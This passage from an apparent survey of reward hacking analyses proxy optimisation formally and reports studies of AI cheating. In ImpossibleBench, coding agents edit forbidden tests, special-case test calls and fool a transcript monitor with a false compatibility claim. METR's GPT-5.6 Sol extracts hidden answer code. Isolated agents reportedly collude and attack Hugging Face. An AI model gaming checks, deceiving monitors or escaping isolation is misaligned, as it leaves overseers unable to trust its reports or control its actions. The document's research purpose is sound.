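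Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. For any given prompt, each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant. The average improvement in true reward is then at most

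$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limits the policy because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about any others. However a developer uses the data, the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$. The best of many normal draws improves only very slowly with the number of draws, as in the earlier table of candidates.

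If every answer is relevant and $K$ does not limit the improvement, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises this bound by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels. They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly as $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

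They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxies with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a curve in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%. When the labels for these proxies were noisy, the $\ln M$ curve fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Curves in $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse throughout. These results strongly support sharply diminishing returns, but support the exact formula somewhat less.

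These results agree with the early part of the older curves, where the gold score grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. They explain this growth and add a limit that depends on the data, but they don't explain why the gold score later falls. In the mathematical construction that reaches the bound, the proxy reward of each answer is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Maximising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average, so the gain would level off with further optimisation. A real reward model can do worse because its scores are not correct posterior expectations, which leaves it subject to the optimizer's curse. Combining several reward models is one attempt to reduce this problem.

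The experiment has some of the same limits as its predecessor. A model again supplied the preferences. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to sampled answers with high proxy scores, rather than training a policy.

### Coding agents that exploit their tests

Developers also train language models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, so no network has to guess what people would like. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these rewards are still proxies because they cover so little. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a careful derivation. Similarly, tests of code check a limited number of cases, and a program can handle those cases specially.

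ImpossibleBench measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. Zhong and colleagues took ordinary programming tasks, each with a description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. No solution that followed these instructions could pass, so every pass counted as cheating.

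One study tested models on 349 tasks built from bugs in real software projects and 103 built from self-contained programming problems. Each task had a *one-off* version, which changes the expected result of one test, and a *conflicting* version, which adds a test that contradicts an existing one. On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Two other models from 2025, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, cheated in about half of the conflicting tasks. The rates were much lower on the self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

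The Claude models mostly just edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests could both pass. Other programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. Some detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

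The wording of the instructions affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting versions of the self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but only 1% under the strict one, which told it to stop and report bad tests. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the software projects, it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several safeguards. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from using the other tricks. Giving agents a way to hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating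 on the self-contained problems but only 42–65% on the software projects. One agent fooled its monitor by claiming that it was preserving compatibility with older versions.

These percentages don't measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary work, because an ordinary task usually has an honest solution, which removes much of the incentive. The loosest prompt told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating under it may have come from misjudging which instruction mattered more. The cheating that remained under the strict prompt is better evidence, because that prompt left little room for this mistake.

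It is also unclear whether more capable models do this more. Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer, stronger Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the gold-model experiment, the larger policy overoptimised about as much as the smaller one. Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models improve, but these results only partly support that.

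### A legal model that stopped answering

ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show which rewards produced their behaviour. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions using a deliberately bad reward. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for correct answers.

After training, the model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 7.2%, because it mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses that ended with a proper "yes" or "no" dropped from 90% to 10.9%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. But the 66% figure comes from about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions the trained model answered only five times and was right once. These results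 provide very little evidence about whether its legal reasoning changed.

In many responses, the model may have run out of space before reaching the answer, rather than withholding it through what Sahoo and Shenk call strategic abstention. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was instructed to put the answer at the end. The reward for length continued up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. According to the training records, responses averaged 250 tokens during the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the limit or a learned tendency not to commit was the cause, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

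The proof that abstention is optimal assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length whether or not it gives an answer. Answering then adds nothing to the proxy reward, so a model that always answers at equal length would score just as well. Abstaining has an advantage only if answers tend to come with shorter or plainer text, or if the answer takes up space that could otherwise earn more reward.

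The study is still a useful example of a reward that rose while the designers' purpose failed, though it used one model, one training run and a reward that nobody would choose for a real product. Its monitoring results may be more useful in practice, because they show that a monitor is of little use if it relies on the same surface features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score did not separate good responses from bad ones. A check on whether citations looked genuine also failed to flag any of the 12 case names it found, including five mentions of *Boxx v. Long*. Finding out which of these cases exist would require searching a case-law database.

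### When cheating changes the measurement

Reward hacking also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

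In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

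| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these rules reliably measures the model's real ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole instead of doing the task. Leaving it out removes data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied some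 of those scores and had the right to review the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been unable to complete their tasks honestly because errors had made the tasks impossible. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR analysed the very large volume of records with AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

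### Do these systems pursue their scores?

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that trained systems want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow, because reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm shows why. After the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $R$, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

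$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and $R$ determines how far the parameters move in that direction. The reward is a multiplier that the training algorithm uses. The network need not contain any representation of it, and once training ends the network keeps whatever habits the updates produced.

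Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose training rewards a system for eating pizza. A reward optimizer would skip the pizza if it could get the reward some other way. A system that had come to like pizza would eat it even if the reward stopped. The two could behave identically throughout training, so developers can't tell from a high training reward which one they have made.

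In a 2023 note, Turner limits the argument to methods like the one above, in which the system learns directly which actions to take. A system that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest would pursue reward by design. Both reinforcement learning experiments described here, on the gold model and on legal questions, used methods of the first kind.

This objection doesn't affect the gold-model results. In best-of-n sampling, the selection step does all the optimising and the language model doesn't change, so it doesn't matter whether the model has goals. The same is true of the results on preference data. The reinforcement learning curves also hold, because they describe how the gold score changes as training raises the proxy score, and this requires only that training makes high-scoring answers more common. That also explains the legal model's longer responses,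 but calling its silence strategic would need more evidence.

The coding agents' cheating rates still hold, but it is unclear why the agents cheated. Nobody was rewarding or updating them during the test. They might pursue high scores, or they might have learned a habit of making tests pass, since that was almost always part of the job in training. Some results are evidence against a general pursuit of scores. When GPT-5 could hand a faulty task to a person, it cheated in only 9% of the conflicting software tasks, so it usually gave up the chance to pass, which a reliable reward optimizer would not be expected to do. But the agents might have expected reporting the fault to score best, and ImpossibleBench was not designed to rule this out.

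The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as a simple habit. The agents reasoned about what the scorer would check and worked for days on ways to satisfy it, which is close to what one would expect of systems that pursue a score. But many of them had impossible tasks, so they never had to choose between an honest solution and a high score, and Turner's definition depends on that choice. METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. That is odd for a system that pursues only its own score, though it could make sense for one that pursues the whole group's success.

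This difference matters most for predicting how agents will behave. If agents have learned particular shortcuts, they should cheat mainly in situations that resemble their training, and removing those shortcuts from the training tasks should make them cheat much less. If they pursue the score itself, they should look for new loopholes in unfamiliar settings and hide what they find. The claim by Wang and colleagues that models learn to treat the evaluator as something to game depends on this second possibility or something close to it. One way to test it would be to give agents tasks they can solve honestly, tell them that a particular loophole scores higher, and vary the loophole. Only an agent that pursues the score should switch loopholes each time.

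Whichever explanation is right, the rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, and selecting models by it can favour concealment even if none of them pursues a score. If a developer keeps changing the training until the monitors stop finding cheating, the resulting model may cheat less, or it may cheat in ways the monitors miss. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour.

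## What happens to what the objective leaves out?

Sahoo and Shenk's legal model received no reward for correct answers, and after training it mostly stopped answering. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a general version of this problem. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable to people who care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

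A system gains nothing directly from changing a variable that its objective ignores, so it isn't obvious why it would disturb one. The legal model suggests one possible reason. Its responses had limited space, and an answer took up space that it could have used to earn reward.

### A model of limited resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this competition for resources mathematically. A state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each *feature* that people care about. Higher numbers are better, and each feature has a minimum value $b_i$. A cost function $C$ increases with every feature, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$ and no feature is below its minimum.

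*True utility*, $U(s)$, measures how well a state serves the true objective, and it increases with every feature. *Proxy utility*, $\tilde U$, depends on fewer than $L$ features and increases with each of those. All three functions are continuous. The system starts in a feasible state and moves through other feasible states, by almost any route, until proxy utility approaches the highest value it can reach.

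Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its four features are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

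Suppose that no feature can go below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, at the invented values $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, where true utility is 16. As the system moves resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when every feature is at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues to about $(7.1, 7.1, 0, 0)$, where true utility is only 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar rise and fall for their own version. They also tried every other pair of features as the proxy, and each pair eventually left true utility lower than at the start.

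### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

If the system settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature must be at its minimum there. To see why, suppose that diversity were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would lower the cost without changing the proxy, and the system could spend the saving on a little more revenue. If $k$ is the omitted feature, $j$ is one that the proxy includes, and $e_k$ and $e_j$ are steps of one unit in each, the new state is

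$$s' = s - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j.$$

For any small $\varepsilon$, there is some $\delta > 0$ that keeps $s'$ feasible, because the cost function is continuous and increases with every feature. Proxy utility is higher in $s'$ than in $s$, so $s$ wasn't the maximum. The same argument works for every omitted feature. It doesn't assume that the objective penalises diversity, or even that the system represents diversity.

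The argument requires that having less of any feature always leaves room for more of another, but real features don't always compete in this way. A university department whose staff are exhausted will probably publish fewer papers, so a head who maximises publications has a reason to protect the staff's health, at least up to the point where better health stops increasing publications. Health would not fall to its minimum even though the objective doesn't include it, so Russell's "often" is more accurate than "always" would be.

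However, the proof uses no facts about true utility, so it also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what people want, as Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose a department head cares only about discoveries but counts publications, which are correlated with them. If papers and discoveries compete for the same working hours, maximising publications reduces discoveries to their minimum, however strong the correlation was at first.

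### An example with two features

Neth gives an example that is small enough to follow in full. The features are $x$ and $y$, say happiness and beauty. True utility is $x + y$, and the feasible states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just $x$. The best feasible state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64.

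Suppose the system starts at $(3, 3)$, where resource use is 16, below the limit. It can increase $x$ to 3.58 without changing $y$. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty. A small increase in $x$ then reduces $y$ by $2^x/2^y$ times as much, and this ratio grows as $x$ rises and $y$ falls.

| State $(x, y)$ | True utility | Loss of $y$ per small unit of $x$ gained |
|---|---|---|
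| (3, 3) | 6.00 | none |
| (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2) | 6.00 | 4 |
| (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | 9 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 19 |

The last steps cause most of the damage and barely increase the proxy. Between $(4, 2)$ and $(4.25, 0)$, happiness rises by 0.25 and beauty falls by 2. A system that optimises only for happiness makes this trade because its objective increases with happiness, however much beauty is lost.

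If the system starts at $(2, 2)$ instead, it ends at the same point, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Maximising the proxy was better than doing nothing, but the system could have reached a true utility of 6 by increasing $x$ alone and stopping at $(4, 2)$. Whether optimisation "failed" here depends on whether one compares the result with the starting point or with what was possible.

### How low can true utility go?

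The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* concerns losses of any size. It needs a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*: for every number $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. A set of points like this is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction must either run out of resources or arrive somewhere bad. The set ignores the minimums $b_i$, so features can be as low as one likes.

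Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For any level of true utility $u$, however low, any proxy that omits at least one feature, and any omitted feature $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if the minimum value of $k$, $b_k$, is below $B$, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower.

The proof that Compactness is sufficient extends the earlier argument. The set of feasible states with true utility of at least $u$ is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy utility. Lowering the omitted feature $k$ a little from that state frees resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. If $b_k$ is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy utility than any state in the set. A system that maximises the proxy must eventually exceed the set's highest proxy utility, and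 from then on true utility is below $u$.

In the example with happiness and beauty, the minimum for $y$ was zero. Lowering it makes the final state much worse:

| Minimum for $y$ | Final value of $x$ | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, so lowering the minimum from 0 to −10 raises the proxy by only 0.07 while true utility falls by almost 10. In any one world the loss is limited, because true utility cannot fall below its value when every feature is at its minimum. The "arbitrarily low" utility in the theorem comes from comparing worlds with lower and lower minimums.

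Neth gives an example that violates Compactness by changing the resource limit to $x + y \le 5$ and true utility to $x + 2y$, with $y$ as the proxy. Giving up one unit of $x$ now always allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much. The system therefore reduces $x$ to its minimum, which is exactly what people would want. Compactness fails because $x$ can fall without limit while true utility stays at 4, for example from $(-2, 3)$ to $(-96, 50)$. The theorem therefore requires that trades between features eventually stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that they usually would, because each extra unit of a feature adds less utility than the last or uses more of the resource.

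### Neth's objections and two other conditions

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not imply that anyone is worse off. The example starting from $(2, 2)$ satisfies Compactness, yet the system makes things better because beauty cannot fall below zero. The system would do harm from that starting point only if the minimum for $y$ were below about −0.26. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that at least one omitted feature must have a sufficiently low minimum, but the theorem gives no reason to think that real features do.

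Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true utility can never be less than some number $m$, then every state has utility of at least $m$. The set in the definition then contains every state that satisfies the resource limit, and this set extends downwards for ever. Neth's illustration replaces $x + y$ with

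$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all the states exactly as before, and the system still moves from $(3, 3)$ to the worse state $(4.25, 0)$. Compactness held for the old function and fails for the new one, although nothing about the failure has changed.

This second objection doesn't show that the theorem is wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to find when losses can be arbitrarily large, which they can't be if utility has a lower limit. But most designers want to know whether their system will do any harm at all, and Compactness is a poor guide to that. Neth proposes two conditions that are better guides.

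- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy leaves every omitted feature at its minimum, so Minimal Balance implies that the system cannot end in the best possible state. Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. Both conditions hold in the two-feature example starting from $(3, 3)$, because the best state with no beauty is worth 4.25 and the start is worth 6. If the system starts from $(2, 2)$, only Minimal Balance holds. The conditions' implications are correct in both cases, and replacing $x+y$ with $\sigma(x+y)$ does not change which conditions hold, because both depend only on how true utility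 ranks the states.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people who bargain over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the features, but a good settlement would probably give the others something too. For Actual Balance, Neth argues that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a department's papers have some significance now, and if they lost all of it, no number of extra papers would make up for the loss.

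Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that losing the feature entirely would be worse than the status quo. Most of the mathematics goes into proving that omitted features fall to their minimum. Designers can still use the condition to check whether their own objective omits anything that exists now and whose complete loss no gain in the proxy could outweigh. The accuracy of the stories in a news app might well qualify, while a program that plans a warehouse's shelves may have no such feature.

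Neth also measures the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. In the example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from $(3, 3)$ and −0.25 from $(2, 2)$, where the negative value means that true utility rose. Discovering and maximising the true objective would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.40 in utility, but designers would usually have to estimate the ideal proxy loss without knowing the true objective.

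These results describe the state that the system approaches in the limit. Without further assumptions about the route, they don't determine how fast the system gets there or what happens on the way. From $(3, 3)$, the system could increase $x$ first and raise true utility for a while. It could also jump almost directly to $(3.1, 0)$, since that is a higher value of $x$, and true utility would then fall to 3.1 before recovering to 4.25. Gao and colleagues did locate a peak in their experiments on reward models, but by measuring particular systems. A designer who knows only that Actual Balance holds can't tell when the harm will begin, or whether it will begin before the system is retired.

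### Would it help to mention every feature?

A proxy can also be wrong by including every feature people care about but weighing them badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every such feature but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. On a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Some proxies of this kind lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is part of the objective.

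Cross and colleagues prove a general result about the states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to true utility of $\eta$ or less exactly when one of these states has true utility of $\eta$ or less. In the two-feature example, the worst such states are the corners $(4.25, 0)$ and $(0, 4.25)$. A proxy that includes both features can therefore do as much damage as one that omits beauty, but no more.

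Suppose the proxy includes both features, as $wx + y$, while true utility is still $x + y$. The system stops where the amount of $y$ lost per extra unit of $x$, at the margin, equals $w$, so the last column of the first table shows where it stops for each weight. With $w = 4$, it stops at $(4, 2)$. It gives up beauty completely only if $w$ is 19 or more. With $w = 2$, it stops at about $(3.74, 2.74)$, where true utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible value. In this example, including a feature with roughly the right weight is far better than leaving it out.

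Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They acknowledge this, and note that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies training might produce. *Fragility of Value* also leaves open how much a designer would have to specify to be safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures that amount in bits.

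Neth presents the difficulty as a dilemma for anyone who applies decision theory. A detailed utility function might capture what people value, but nobody can write it down. Maximising a simple one that people can write down, such as money, eventually does harm under the conditions above. Designers might avoid the dilemma by making the system's preferences consistent instead of writing a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$.

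Neth replies that consistency does not restrict which utility function the system maximises, so a system that would kill everyone could have perfectly consistent preferences. If the designers also require the system to learn people's preferences, that task is as hard as finding the true utility function, because under suitable assumptions the preferences determine the utility function and vice versa.

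### Two repairs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two changes to how the system works. One is to keep the omitted features exactly as they are. Let $s_{\mathcal J}$ be the features that the proxy includes, and $s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}$ the starting values of the others. The designers use the proxy

$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\, s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}\big).$$

As long as the omitted features stay at their starting values, any gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. In the two-feature example, a system that starts at $(3, 3)$ and must keep beauty at 3 stops at $(3.58, 3)$, where true utility is 6.58. If it starts at $(2, 2)$ and must keep beauty at 2, it stops at $(4, 2)$, where true utility is 6.00.

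This guarantees an improvement whenever the system can raise the proxy, but it doesn't guarantee the best result, because the system can't correct a bad starting level of beauty. It is also hard to implement, because the designers would have to stop the system from affecting many features, some of which they may not know about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite research on doing this by limiting a system's overall effect on the world, but they expect the task to remain difficult.

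The other repair is to update the proxy repeatedly. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. By itself, this guarantees very little, because between inspections a wasteful system could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. A person who wants to be safe against the worst case can only switch the system off at once, which gains nothing.

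Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*. It may take resources from omitted features, but only to increase the proxy, and it wastes nothing. The person then chooses which features to include by their *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much true utility a feature adds for each extra unit of resources. If the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities, the system moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. For small enough changes, every increase in the proxy then also increases true utility.

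Suppose the state is $(4, 2)$. The sensitivity of happiness is about 0.09 and that of beauty about 0.36, so the person makes beauty the proxy. Moving resources from $x$ to $y$ at first raises true utility, from 6.00 to 6.64 at the point where the two sensitivities are equal. If nobody intervenes there, the system keeps moving resources and lowers true utility, which is back to 6.00 at $(2, 4)$ and ends at 4.25 at $(0, 4.25)$.

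This repair therefore works only if the system changes the world more slowly than people notice and respond, and lets them change its objective. Wiener's bottle factory was dangerous because conditions much like these were missing.

The two repairs together can achieve more than either alone. At each stage, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the system keeps all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if Compactness holds and each extra unit of a feature adds no more value and takes no fewer resources than the one before.

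The recommendation system, for example, starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ with a true utility of 16. The designers first let it trade diversity for revenue, with the other two features fixed, until it reaches $(5, 1, 5, 7)$ and a true utility of 18. They then let it trade well-being for engagement quality, which brings it to $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and the maximum of 20. Each stage involves only two features, but the designers have to use all four over the whole process.

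Neth objects that these repairs require measurements that the designers lacked, which is why they used a proxy. The right features to include change as the state changes, so the designers must be able to measure every feature. They also need to know how each feature affects true utility to calculate sensitivities, and they have to notice when the omitted features change in order to keep them fixed. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm, and mentions that stopping optimisation when things get worse requires less knowledge. Using several proxies can also help, but not with a feature that none of them measures.

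The objection is strongest for features that nobody can measure. If the omitted features are measurable but expensive to measure, updating the proxy may still be practical, because the system needs a score for every action while the designers need to check those features only occasionally. The designers may not need exact sensitivities if they can tell which feature most needs more resources. A company that runs a recommendation system could use clicks for daily training and pay for a careful study of content diversity every few months. Community well-being would be harder to handle because it may decline slowly and for many reasons, so even a good study might not show whether the recommendations were responsible.

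## Can designers write an objective that is safe to maximise?

In the example of happiness and beauty, a proxy that gave each feature roughly the right weight did far less harm than one that left beauty out. How good an objective must be before a system can safely maximise it depends on what designers count as safe. They might require that a higher score never goes with a worse result, but this is almost impossible to guarantee. Or they might only require that the system does no worse than the behaviour it started from. Many proxies meet this weaker requirement, but designers can't identify them from how well they have worked so far.

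### A proxy that never reverses a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

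$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A single pair like this is enough, even if no training run would move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, because reinforcement learning is hard to predict. It often settles on a policy far from optimal, and a better algorithm can suddenly produce new behaviour.

They illustrate the definition with a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the designers reward cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. A plan with a higher score cleans at least one more rewarded room, so the owner is no worse off even if the robot skips the kitchen. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher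 than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

Slightly wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable, but they don't always. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designers give 1 point for each. This proxy is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores more points is also worth more. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen (2 points against 1) and are worth less (2.5 against 3).

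An unhackable proxy may not be useful. The robot that gets points only for the attic and the bedroom has no reason to clean the kitchen. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, because changing policy can't raise the score, but a system that maximised it could do anything.

### How three policies reverse a ranking

The robot chooses from a short list of plans. Most trained systems have many more policies available, because they choose their actions with some randomness. A language model, for example, draws each word from a probability distribution. This makes unhackability much harder to achieve, as an invented example with three options shows:

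| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

If the system has to pick one option outright, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse option above a better one, although it gives B and C the same reward. But if the system can also toss a coin between A and C, switching from B to the coin toss raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 5 and lowers the expected true reward from 6 to 5.

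A more accurate proxy score for B makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the proxy gives B 5.9 points. A policy that picks A with probability 59.5%, and C otherwise, has an expected value of 5.95 on both measures, so it beats B on the proxy even though B's true reward of 6 is higher. As long as A scores 10 and C scores 0, only a proxy score of exactly 6 for B prevents every such reversal.

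Skalse and colleagues use essentially this argument for policies that can depend on the past, since such a policy can toss a coin once and then stick to the result. The argument doesn't carry over directly to policies that depend only on the current state. In a hallway, for example, choosing a direction once and walking that way is different from choosing again at every step. For these policies, the proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

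$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The conclusion is the same. On the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.)

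The result still holds if we consider only policies that training is likely to produce, such as those whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the maximum or those that are almost deterministic. It holds because each of these sets leaves room for small changes of probability in every direction.

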